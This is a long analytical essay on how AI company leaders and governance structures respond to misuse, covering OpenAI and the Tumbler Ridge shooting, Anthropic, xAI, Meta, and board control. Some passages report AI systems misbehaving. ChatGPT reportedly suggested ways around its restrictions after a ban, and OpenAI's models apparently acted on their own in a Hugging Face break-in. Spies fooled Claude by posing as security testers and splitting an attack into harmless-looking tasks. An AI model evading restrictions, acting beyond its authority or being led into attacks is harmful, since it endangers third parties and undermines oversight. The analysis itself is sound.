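On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local school before killing herself.

In June 2025, eight months before the shooting in Canada, OpenAI's automated system flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account after she had described gun violence over several days. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought she might commit real violence and urged the company's leaders to tell Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI only banned the account.

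OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, why the company had not contacted the police (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, OpenAI's staff had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required, based on what they could see at the time.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account after the ban, and OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed it. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police. Mother Jones later reported that ChatGPT had suggested ways around its restrictions after the ban. In late September, Vennavally-Rao (2026) wrote in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* that the reporter was still waiting for answers from OpenAI.

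Hindsight makes it easy to condemn the decision not to call the police. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. Suppose reviewers at a chatbot company see 10,000 worrying conversations a year, and five of those users will go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, the company reports 20 users, including one of the five. Under a looser rule, it reports 1,000, including four of the five. The looser rule might prevent three more attacks, but it would also send the police to 977 more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

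It is also uncertain whether a report would have saved anyone. Local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health and had temporarily removed guns from it. Given that history, they might have taken a warning from OpenAI very seriously, or they might have made another visit that changed nothing.

These points make the decision understandable, but the leaders had more than a general rule to go on. They had the judgement of staff who had read the conversations and were alarmed by them. Hospital executives in Chester faced a similar choice when doctors brought them a suspicion they could not prove. Outsiders cannot tell how often OpenAI's staff had asked for a report in other cases and been wrong.

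### Who decided?

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints that people who had been at the school filed on 2 September against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police. They say that Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs team, or someone under him overruled the investigators with Altman's approval.

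The plaintiffs make this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning they think it is true but cannot yet prove it directly. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations considerations play no role. In his reply to Bond, he did not name the person who made the final decision.

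If Kwon is right, senior people applied a cautious rule too strictly, but if the plaintiffs are right, executives put the company's image ahead of a warning, much as the Thirlwall Inquiry found at the Countess of Chester. The two accounts would call for different remedies, and the public evidence doesn't show which is correct.

More evidence may come out soon. In December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the release of the attacker's ChatGPT conversations with most of the redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) and The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The conversations should show how alarming her messages were. The court would need OpenAI's internal messages from June 2025 to learn who overruled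 whom.

### Altman's apology and what OpenAI changed

Altman's public tone was very different from Musk's. He spoke to Solomon about what the company would change, and he promised British Columbia's premier, David Eby, that he would apologise to the town. Tumbler RidgeLines (2026), a local newspaper, published his letter in late April, about ten weeks after the shooting. That was a month after the promise, according to CJDC-TV's *OpenAI CEO sends apology letter to Tumbler Ridge*. Altman wrote that the town had needed time to grieve. He also admitted a specific failure, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

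Relations with the victims then got worse. In September Eby said OpenAI had walked away from mediation, which he called inexcusable, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province sued OpenAI and Altman later that month. OpenAI also fought to keep the attacker's conversations sealed, arguing that a federal privacy law covered them. Kwon maintains that the company has respected the victims and the legal process. A company may have good reasons to protect users' records, but families who wanted to know what happened had to wait for a judge's decision.

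OpenAI promised fairly specific changes. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases, and that reviewers can report a user even if the user has not revealed a target, a weapon and a time. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on how sensitive its automated system is. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the account it banned in June 2025 under the new rules.

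O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the new rules with experts "several months ago". If the looser rules were in place before February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned and might have found Van Rootselaar. Global News asked exactly when the rules had changed but did not get an answer. Solomon said OpenAI would apply its new standards to old cases, but *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit.

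O'Leary's assurance about the June 2025 account is also a weak test, because anyone can adjust a rule to catch a case whose outcome they already know. A better test would mix that case with hundreds of old ones, remove the names and see which ones reviewers send to the police. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI explains how a flagged conversation moves from software to trained reviewers, then to a deeper investigation and sometimes to the police. OpenAI gives no figures there for how many users it reports or how often the reports are mistaken.

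### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) summarises his essay in The Atlantic, in which he says that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He blames the culture rather than a missing rule, and he told Simon (2026) in an NPR interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken".

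Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a product, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he writes that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

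Learning by trial and error makes sense when mistakes are small and reversible. If an image filter blocks a swimwear shop, the company can fix the filter the next day. OpenAI also improved its rules on contacting the police after Tumbler Ridge, but eight people had already been killed.

Robinson's testimony carries weight because he gave his name and had seen the safety work behind many launches. But he is one person, and his example was the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's models acted on their own, without a user misusing them. His complaint is consistent with the warnings employees had emailed to executives before that break-in. It is weaker evidence about the staff who review violent conversations, who may work under different managers and see the culture differently. Finding out whether they agree with him would require a survey by department.

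### Anthropic's reports on misuse of Claude

Anthropic publishes reports on people who have misused its model, Claude. In August 2025 it described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. In November 2025 it reported a spying campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The spies told Claude it was doing legitimate security testing and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude then carried out most of the work against about 30 targets, and a few of the attacks succeeded.

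Anthropic said it noticed the campaign in mid-September, spent ten days working out its extent, banned accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. This is a good record on incident response, as the company also told the public within about two months and explained how the attackers had fooled the model.

But nearly everything outsiders know about the case comes from Anthropic, which chose to publish it. Some security specialists complained that the report lacked the technical details defenders need to recognise the same attackers elsewhere. Such reports may also help sell the model, because they show it is powerful enough to run a spying campaign. And Anthropic can describe only the misuse it has caught, so outsiders can learn little from its reports about what share of campaigns it catches.

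Companies should still publish such reports. A rival that never looked for spies would have nothing to publish and might appear safer, just as a hospital team that hides its errors records fewer than one that reports them. The reports do not show how involved Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was. His conduct is easier to see in a dispute with the US military.

### Amodei's refusal

Anthropic let the US military use Claude but, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and killing without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allowed. Amodei refused in February 2026, the same week Anthropic dropped its older promise to pause training.

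The refusal cost Anthropic a $200 million contract and led the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the government also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors they could not do even unrelated business with it.

Courts have since disagreed about these measures. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain label in a separate case, with one judge dissenting. Anthropic was considering its options (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

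The Pentagon's defenders can plausibly argue that elected governments, not software companies, should decide how an army uses a lawful tool. Whether mass surveillance counts as misuse also depends on whether one considers the law or the people under surveillance. But the episode is unusually good evidence of whether a chief executive will protect a limit under pressure, because a company that cared only about money would probably have given way once the threat grew from one contract to its business with every military contractor.

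Amodei may have had other reasons for refusing. Taking a public stand can win customers and help a company recruit, and Anthropic may have expected to win in court. A leader who resists the Pentagon also won't necessarily pay for enough reviewers to catch ordinary fraud. A company can write limits on a single large customer into a contract, and that customer will object openly if it dislikes them, but a swindler will lie to the model.

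### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They object that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's broken promise to pause. Anthropic had defended breaking it by pointing to its competitors.

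Even if the signers are right about this, Anthropic may still handle misuse well. They mostly object to what the company is building, whereas its misuse reports cover what users do with models it has already released. A good record on one kind of safety should not reassure anyone about another. DuPont, for example, was good at preventing falls but bad at preventing gas leaks.

The organiser is not a neutral judge of the companies compared here. Its founder, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, and its current leader, Devin Kim, is suing xAI. These connections could bias the organiser in opposite directions, and more than a thousand other people signed the statement, so they are not a good reason to dismiss it.

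### Four companies on one yardstick

Each delay in the table runs from the first credible warning, including warnings from a company's own staff or software.

| | xAI | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Grok undresses people in photos | Chatbots flirt with children | Tumbler Ridge attacker's account | Spying campaign of 2025 |
| Chief executive's conduct | Musk joked about the images as they spread | Zuckerberg allegedly wanted looser rules and rejected a parental control | Altman apologised; his part in the decision is in dispute | Amodei's part is unknown; he separately refused to lift military limits |
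| Safeguard affected | Image filter | Rules and parental controls for minors | Reports to police, detection of returning users | Monitoring and account bans |
| Time to acknowledge | About seven months | About a year and a half; weeks after Reuters asked | About eight months | About two months |
| Time to contain | About seven months, and then only partly | About two years | First account banned the same month; second account missed until after the attack | Ten-day investigation, with bans along the way |
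| Disclosure and help | Some images removed; no count of victims | Confirmed the document and removed the passages | Explained its decision and apologised; resisted releasing the chats | Described the method and warned the targets |
| Tested correction | None reported; outside tests found gaps | None reported | Says it would now report the account; no wider test published | No outside test published |

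Some of these comparisons are unfair. Meta's staff warned about a product it had not yet widely released, so a more generous count of Meta's delay would start in August 2025, with the questions from Reuters. Companies do not normally announce that they have banned one disturbing user, so OpenAI's eight months are not the same sort of delay as xAI's seven. Anthropic is the only company that picked its own case.

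Meta resembles xAI most closely. In both companies a controlling owner apparently disliked restrictions, staff objected, and the main fixes came after reporters or governments intervened. OpenAI fits the pattern less well, because Altman said nothing contemptuous about safety, yet the company ignored a warning from its own staff. Evidently, having a chief executive who is respectful about safety doesn't guarantee that a company will act on such warnings.

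None of the four companies published a convincing test of its correction. This may be the most useful row for a regulator, but it cannot be used to compare the chief executives' leadership, because all four companies share this weakness.

### Why four famous cases cannot establish a correlation

With only four companies, a striking pattern can easily arise by luck. Musk and Zuckerberg control their companies' votes, while Altman and Amodei do not. If control had no effect, the two controlled companies would still have the two worst responses one time in six. If conduct had no effect, a ranking of the four leaders by conduct would still perfectly match a ranking of their companies by response one time in 24.

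Those odds assume that the ratings are independent, but they aren't, because anyone who scores Musk's conduct already knows how the Grok episode ended. The evidence also differs from company to company. A lawsuit exposed Meta's internal messages, and Musk posts his thoughts online. Very little has come out about how Amodei runs Anthropic day to day, which may be part of why he looks better.

Selective press coverage also distorts the comparison. Suppose 100 companies each have one case of misuse. Half have careless leaders and half have careful ones, and 25 companies in each group respond badly, so leadership makes no difference. If journalists cover a company only when its leader is careless or its response is bad, they will cover all 50 companies with careless leaders, but only the 25 with careful leaders that responded badly. Among the companies covered, half of those with careless leaders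 and all of those with careful leaders will have responded badly, so a reader would wrongly conclude that careful leadership makes a bad response more likely.

Selection can also exaggerate the harm careless leaders do, if journalists look hardest at companies whose owners they already distrust. Nobody can tell which way the sample is biased without knowing how the cases became famous.

Public databases of AI incidents are useful for finding cases, but they rely heavily on news reports, so they can miss cases where a company prevented harm. The OECD's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026), an entry in an international database of this kind, reports 37 lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge. If an OpenAI reviewer had called the police in June 2025 and officers had permanently removed the guns, there would probably have been no news story and no entry.

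### What a fair sample would need

A fair study would choose companies without regard to their scandals, for example by including every company whose chatbot or image tool has more than a million users. Raters who did not know the outcomes would score each leader's earlier conduct, and researchers would measure misuse over the following year in the same way at every company.

Researchers could compare companies by sending the same abusive requests to every product, as the Reuters journalists did when they tried Grok's prompts on its rivals. This gives each company the same test, whether or not it has been in the news. The test doesn't measure how a company treats victims or whether it notices a dangerous user, so researchers would also need a random sample of real cases from the companies' own records.

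Those records should include misuse that staff stopped quietly. If one company stops 990 of 1,000 serious attempts at misuse in a year and another stops ten of 20, each ends up with ten victims and ten bad headlines, even though the first failed 1% of the time and the second 50%. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so OpenAI would have more dangerous users than a small rival even if its safeguards were better.

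Companies have little reason to hand over such records if a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer can use them. They might agree to give them to an independent body that publishes only totals, with severe penalties for leaving cases out. Researchers would still need to examine a random sample of ordinary conversations, with the names removed, to check for misuse that nobody at the company had noticed.

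The sample would also have to be fairly large. In Tucker's Saskatchewan data, the correlation between a chief executive's commitment to safety and lost-time injuries was −0.33. Researchers would need about 70 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size. Far fewer than 70 companies develop the most capable models, so a study would have to include smaller companies that build products on those models.

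Following companies through a change of leader, and comparing them with similar companies whose leader stayed, would help more than adding incidents from the same few companies. Twenty incidents at Meta would all have happened under Zuckerberg, so they would provide a lot of evidence about Meta but very little about chief executives in general.

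## Can anyone inside a company overrule a controlling owner?

Few companies build frontier AI models, so it is hard to measure how much a chief executive's character matters. It is easier to find out who could stop a chief executive from making a dangerous decision, because companies that sell shares to the public must explain who controls them. SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, listed its shares that June and had to describe Elon Musk's powers in detail.

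A simple test of any internal check is whether the person it constrains can fire the person who enforces it. Suppose the photo-editing company has a safety director who can delay a launch. If the founder can fire her, she can delay it only as long as the founder allows.

### How Musk's votes add up

SpaceX has two main classes of shares. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus, the company would have about 5.70 billion Class B shares and 7.4 billion Class A shares after the offering. Class B would therefore have about 88% of the votes with about 44% of the shares.

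Musk owns 91.6% of the Class B shares and some Class A shares, which together give him 82.4% of all votes. SpaceX later announced that the banks that ran the offering had taken up their option on extra shares, which lowers the figure to 82.3%. *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company* (Tully, 2026) gives 79%, and *SpaceX IPO Governance* (National Law Review, 2026) gives 85.1%, apparently because they used earlier share counts.

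About a fifth of all SpaceX votes come from shares that Musk has not yet earned. He can already vote 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares, but he will own most of them outright only if the company reaches certain market values and founds a permanent colony of a million people on Mars.

Musk could also sell most of his shares without losing control of the board. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five of the eight. Class B shares generally become Class A shares when sold, so each sale shrinks the class. Other people own only about 480 million Class B shares, so if Musk kept 500 million, less than 4% of the company, he would still have a majority of the class and could choose five directors. His restricted shares alone would be more than enough for that majority.

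### Who can remove him?

Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and there is no majority without his votes. The other seven directors can oppose him in a meeting, but he can replace all of them, four through his Class B shares and three through his majority of the combined vote.

Musk has argued against this much power at another of his companies. In July 2025 he told Tesla's investors that he wanted enough votes to stop activist shareholders from ousting him, but not so much control that the board couldn't fire him if he went "crazy" (Fortune, 2025). By May 2026 he was defending that much control at SpaceX, writing in a post that he needed to keep the company focused on taking life to other planets and not on somebody's quarterly bonus (Teslarati, *Elon Musk explains why he cannot be fired from SpaceX*, 2026).

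SpaceX is a "controlled company", the stock exchange Nasdaq's term for one in which a single person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq does not require such a company to have a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees for pay and nominations. SpaceX uses part of this exemption. One of the three members of its pay and nominating committee is Antonio Gracias, a longtime associate of Musk whom the board does not count as independent.

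SpaceX's board considers five of its eight directors independent. Under Nasdaq's rules, that mostly means they have no close business or family ties to the company. Their independence doesn't stop Musk from replacing them. The company planned an audit committee, whose duties include legal compliance, but no committee for safety or misuse.

Shareholders who think directors have harmed a company can usually sue them on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit. At SpaceX, only shareholders who together hold at least 3% of the company can do so, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offering price. SpaceX also bars class actions and jury trials, and requires shareholders to bring their cases in the Texas Business Court. Under the prospectus, a case goes to arbitration only if another court refuses to send it to the Business Court, though press reports often say that SpaceX forces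 shareholders into arbitration.

### Objections and the case for founder control

Some of the largest American pension funds objected to SpaceX's structure before the listing. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026) wrote *Letter to SpaceX re* on behalf of public funds in New York and California with more than $1 trillion in assets. Tully reports that they called the structure the most favourable to management ever brought to US markets at that scale. In June, the Maryland Comptroller (2026) announced a similar letter from a coalition of 13 state financial officers, led by the Council of Institutional Investors. The shares still rose 19% on their first day of trading.

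*Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2026) argues that even investors who think Musk is the best person to run the company should be concerned. He could make SpaceX more valuable but keep an unfair share of the gain. He is 54 and may be a worse leader at 74, and if he dies, control will pass to people the prospectus does not name. He could sell most of his stake and so have less to lose from bad decisions. He is also free to spend as much time as he likes on other work, as he did when he ran a government cost-cutting drive.

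Musk's limited time is the point most relevant to misuse, because an owner who runs several companies cannot personally check whether an image filter works. If Devin Kim's allegation that his supervisor ignored Musk's instructions on safety testing is true, how closely Musk paid attention to the testing would have mattered more than his opinions about it.

But Bebchuk, Kastiel and the pension officials are mainly protecting investors' money. Giving other shareholders more votes would help the women in the altered photos only if those shareholders cared about the women or feared that the scandal would cost the company money. In coal mines, safety violations rose after ownership became more dispersed, which is a reason to doubt that public shareholders would be stricter than Musk.

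Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX’s supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, defend founder control on similar grounds. They argue that a founder with most of the votes can hold managers to account better than scattered shareholders can, and can resist pressure for quick profits. They cite Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose founders kept paying for AI research and self-driving cars for years while analysts urged them to cut spending. A founder could protect an expensive safety team in the same way.

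Sonnenfeld and Tian's evidence is weaker than their argument. They looked at the ten dual-class companies that had performed best over two decades, and found that the founders or families who had stayed in control for more than 20 years all did better after their first ten years. But companies whose controllers did worse in their second decade would be unlikely to appear in a list of the ten best. Sonnenfeld and Tian accept that dual-class companies tend to be either very good or very bad. They advise investors to judge the controller's character and record, but if investors misjudge him or he changes, they cannot replace him.

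Many critics want extra votes to expire, usually seven to 15 years after a company lists. SpaceX's have no expiry date. The Star's *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) quotes the Council of Institutional Investors' warning that a "founder-knows-best approach" can entrench managers over time. Such an expiry date would have made no difference in Grok's case, because xAI was less than three years old when users began digitally undressing people with the chatbot on a large scale.

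### Meta's board

Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta but has about 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. This lets him choose every director. Outside shareholders have repeatedly backed proposals for equal voting rights, but his votes have defeated them. Meta's board can dismiss him as chief executive, which SpaceX's board cannot do to Musk, but Zuckerberg could then elect a new board that would reinstate him. He can remove directors at will, except those on a privacy committee that Meta had to create under a federal settlement.

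A controlling owner can also voluntarily give up a little power, as Zuckerberg has at Meta. The company pays for an Oversight Board of outside experts, who review its decisions to remove or keep posts on its social networks. Their rulings on individual posts are binding, they have overturned many of Meta's decisions, and Zuckerberg cannot dismiss them for a ruling he dislikes. But their advice on general policy isn't binding, and they do not approve chatbots before launch, so they could not have given parents the off switch that Meta's child safety staff wanted.

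### OpenAI's board and the week Altman was fired

In November 2023 OpenAI's board, unlike SpaceX's, had the power to dismiss the chief executive. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, had no special votes. On 17 November the board dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave few details.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Many employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had a financial reason to want him back. They had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt.

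OpenAI's board had the power to remove Altman and used it, but the removal did not last because the board could not keep the staff or investors on its side. A clear public explanation might have helped. A law firm later concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, so his return was not necessarily a failure to hold a bad leader accountable.

OpenAI completed a reorganisation in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation now appoints the directors of the company that runs the business, and can remove them. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand more safeguards or halt a release. Altman sits on the foundation's board but cannot dismiss committee members by himself.

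The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. But at the time of the reorganisation, nearly all the other foundation directors sat on both boards, so they were largely supervising themselves. Kolter has declined to say whether the committee has ever stopped a release, so it may have done so quietly or never tried.

### Anthropic's trust

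Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds special shares that let it elect a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors after consulting the company. Dario Amodei cannot dismiss them, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

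The trustees cannot order Anthropic to hold back a model. They have to work through directors, who could replace the chief executive or refuse to approve a plan. No public record shows that the trust has blocked anything. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy required the company to consult the trust before changing the policy, yet Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. The trustees may have agreed with that change, so the trust's strength is untested.

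| | SpaceX's board | Meta's board | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal power | Oversees managers, but cannot remove Musk | Oversees managers and may dismiss the chief executive | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Elects directors, eventually a majority |
| Who appoints its members | Musk, through his votes | Zuckerberg, through his votes | The foundation's board | Existing trustees |
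| Can the chief executive dismiss them? | Yes | Yes | Not alone | No, though shareholders can change the trust |
| Known to have blocked an AI release? | No | No | Its chair won't say | No |

OpenAI's committee is the only one of the four bodies with an explicit power to stop a model. But even overseers whom the chief executive cannot dismiss may depend on executives to tell them what is going on, as the non-executive directors did at the Countess of Chester. OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust exist mainly because of fears about very powerful AI, so an untested image filter may seem too minor to bring to them.

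### Does safety need its own department?

Some companies create an internal check by giving a separate team responsibility for safety, an idea Musk rejects. In February 2026, former xAI employees told The Verge that the company neglected safety. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* relays an anonymous former employee's claims that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship. The first claim was probably an exaggeration, since another anonymous source said that basic filters for child abuse material remained.

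When the blogger Zvi quoted these accounts on X, Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" and that it was not "some fake department with no power" meant to reassure outsiders. He added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams but make the safest car and rocket. Zvi reproduces the reply in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*.

His examples are wrong. Zvi points out that Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team, and that SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance. xAI had also advertised for a *Manager, Safety Operations*, whose work might involve violent threats and pornography. The advert is undated, but xAI would not need such a manager if safety were simply everyone's job.

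SpaceX's rockets are also a poor comparison with Grok, because outsiders check the rockets. SpaceX needs a government licence to launch a rocket or bring one back, and NASA had to certify its Dragon capsule before using it for regular crew flights. Nobody outside xAI had to approve Grok's image editor before it went live on X.

NASA's history supports having a separate safety function. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts, investigators recommended an independent engineering authority to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. It would have its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs, so that the people judging whether a shuttle was safe would not suffer if the launch was late.

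Musk is right that a department without power does little good, as Amoco's safety specialists found when the Texas City refinery did not follow their rule on open stacks. But unlike Musk, Hopkins concludes from such failures that companies should give safety specialists more authority.

Making everyone responsible creates a different problem. Suppose 20 engineers share responsibility for an image filter that takes someone 40 hours to retest each time the model changes. Each engineer has their own feature to finish and can reasonably assume that a colleague will do the test. If one person has the job, the chief executive knows whom to ask about it, and that person knows they will be blamed if it isn't done.

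A separate safety team can backfire if engineers start treating safety as someone else's problem. Zvi agrees that everyone should feel responsible but argues that a company also needs specialists, just as it has a finance department even though everyone should avoid wasting money. This seems right, and a company can employ specialists while still expecting everyone to feel responsible.

Musk has since accepted that developers should not be the only judges of their own models. In July 2026 he proposed that leading AI companies review each other's models before release, with the government as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). If a rival can usefully check a model because it did not build it, the same reasoning applies to an independent team inside the company.

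### What staff can do

Employees cannot outvote a controlling owner, but they can warn people, protest together or leave. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and for a promise not to retaliate.

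Who receives a report matters more than whether it is anonymous. At a company like SpaceX, the owner can replace the board members who receive an anonymous report. Anonymity is also hard to preserve in a small team. If only three people have tested a filter, the head of product can easily guess who reported that it doesn't work.

California has required the largest AI developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel since January 2026, and bans retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so it would not cover a warning about an image filter. An older California law protects employees who report something they reasonably believe is illegal. That law could cover a report about sexual images of children, but might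 not cover one about pictures of adults that are cruel but lawful.

Even a strong ban on retaliation usually helps only after the employee has lost the job. Kim's case against xAI still had no reported ruling more than a year after he lost his job, and Grok's image scandal had begun and ended in that time. A court might eventually compensate him, but it could not retroactively install a safeguard.

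Collective protest by employees has changed a decision at a company with controlling owners. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Larry Page and Sergey Brin held most of the votes at its parent company, so they could have ignored the letter, but Google was competing for engineers and had reason to listen. The pledge on weapons lasted until February 2025, when Google removed it.

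SpaceX responded very differently in 2022, when employees circulated a letter calling Musk's behaviour on Twitter a distraction and an embarrassment. The company fired several of the people involved. Officials at the US labour board later accused SpaceX of illegally firing eight employees, and SpaceX went to court to challenge the board's authority. The letter was about Musk's public conduct, so the firings aren't direct evidence of how he treats a warning about a filter. But other employees could see what happened to people who criticised him. One former xAI employee told The Verge, in a passage Zvi quotes, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants".

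Resignations put pressure on an owner only if the owner minds losing the people who leave, and the people who know most about misuse are often not the hardest to replace. Suppose ten of a company's 200 engineers can maintain its most important model. The owner has to negotiate if those ten threaten to leave, but may see a saving if the threat comes from three reviewers who answer abuse reports.

Resigning can also make the company worse. If four of five safety staff leave in protest, the remaining one will find it harder to object to anything, and the owner can replace the others with people who complain less. A resignation does the most good when the person explains it publicly, as David Robinson did at OpenAI. Restrictive exit agreements can prevent people from doing so. In 2024, after reporters revealed that departing OpenAI staff had risked losing their shares if they refused to sign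 agreements not to criticise the company, OpenAI released former employees from those agreements.

Staff will not always push for more safety either. At OpenAI in 2023, almost all employees helped defeat the board that supervised the chief executive.

### Directors' duty to watch

Company law gives directors a personal reason to watch for serious problems. In Delaware, where OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who don't make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting such problems to the board, or who ignore the warnings it produces. The court that established this duty in the 1996 Caremark case called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", and judges dismissed nearly all such claims for the next two decades.

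*Marchand v. Barnhill*, decided by Delaware's Supreme Court in 2019, made these claims more realistic. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder obtained board records and argued that the directors had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results, but the minutes didn't show that the board had heard of them. The court let the case go ahead because food safety was central to an ice cream company. The parties later settled for $60 million.

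The judges also doubted that one of Blue Bell's directors was independent, even though he had no obvious financial conflict and had once voted against the chief executive. Their reason was that he owed his career to the family that ran the company. The same reasoning could apply to directors who have built much of their careers around a founder's companies.

In 2021, a Delaware judge followed *Marchand* in a case against Boeing's directors. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The judge found it plausible that the board had no proper system for monitoring aircraft safety and had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience.

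Both cases settled, so neither court found the directors liable. But the cases give a board good reason to record that it asks about the dangers of its main product. Directors of a Delaware company that sells an image generator would be unwise to have years of minutes that never mention abusive images, especially those that are illegal to make.

Controlling owners can also be sued this way. Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta directors went to trial in Delaware in 2025 over claims that they had failed to protect users' privacy, and they settled on the second day for $190 million.

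SpaceX's shareholders would find such a case much harder to bring because the company moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* notes that controlled companies are most likely to face derivative suits, which is why the 3% ownership threshold for bringing one matters so much. A federal court enforced a similar threshold in March 2026, when it dismissed a case that a holder of 100 shares had brought against the directors of Southwest Airlines, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Upholds Texas’s Stock Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Claims* (2026).

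A group of very large funds might reach 3%, but would then struggle to find evidence because Texas narrowed the right to inspect company records in 2025, according to The Texas Lawbook. The shareholder in *Marchand* used such records to show what the board had never discussed. Delaware also restricted access to records that year, so the difference between the two states is smaller than it was.

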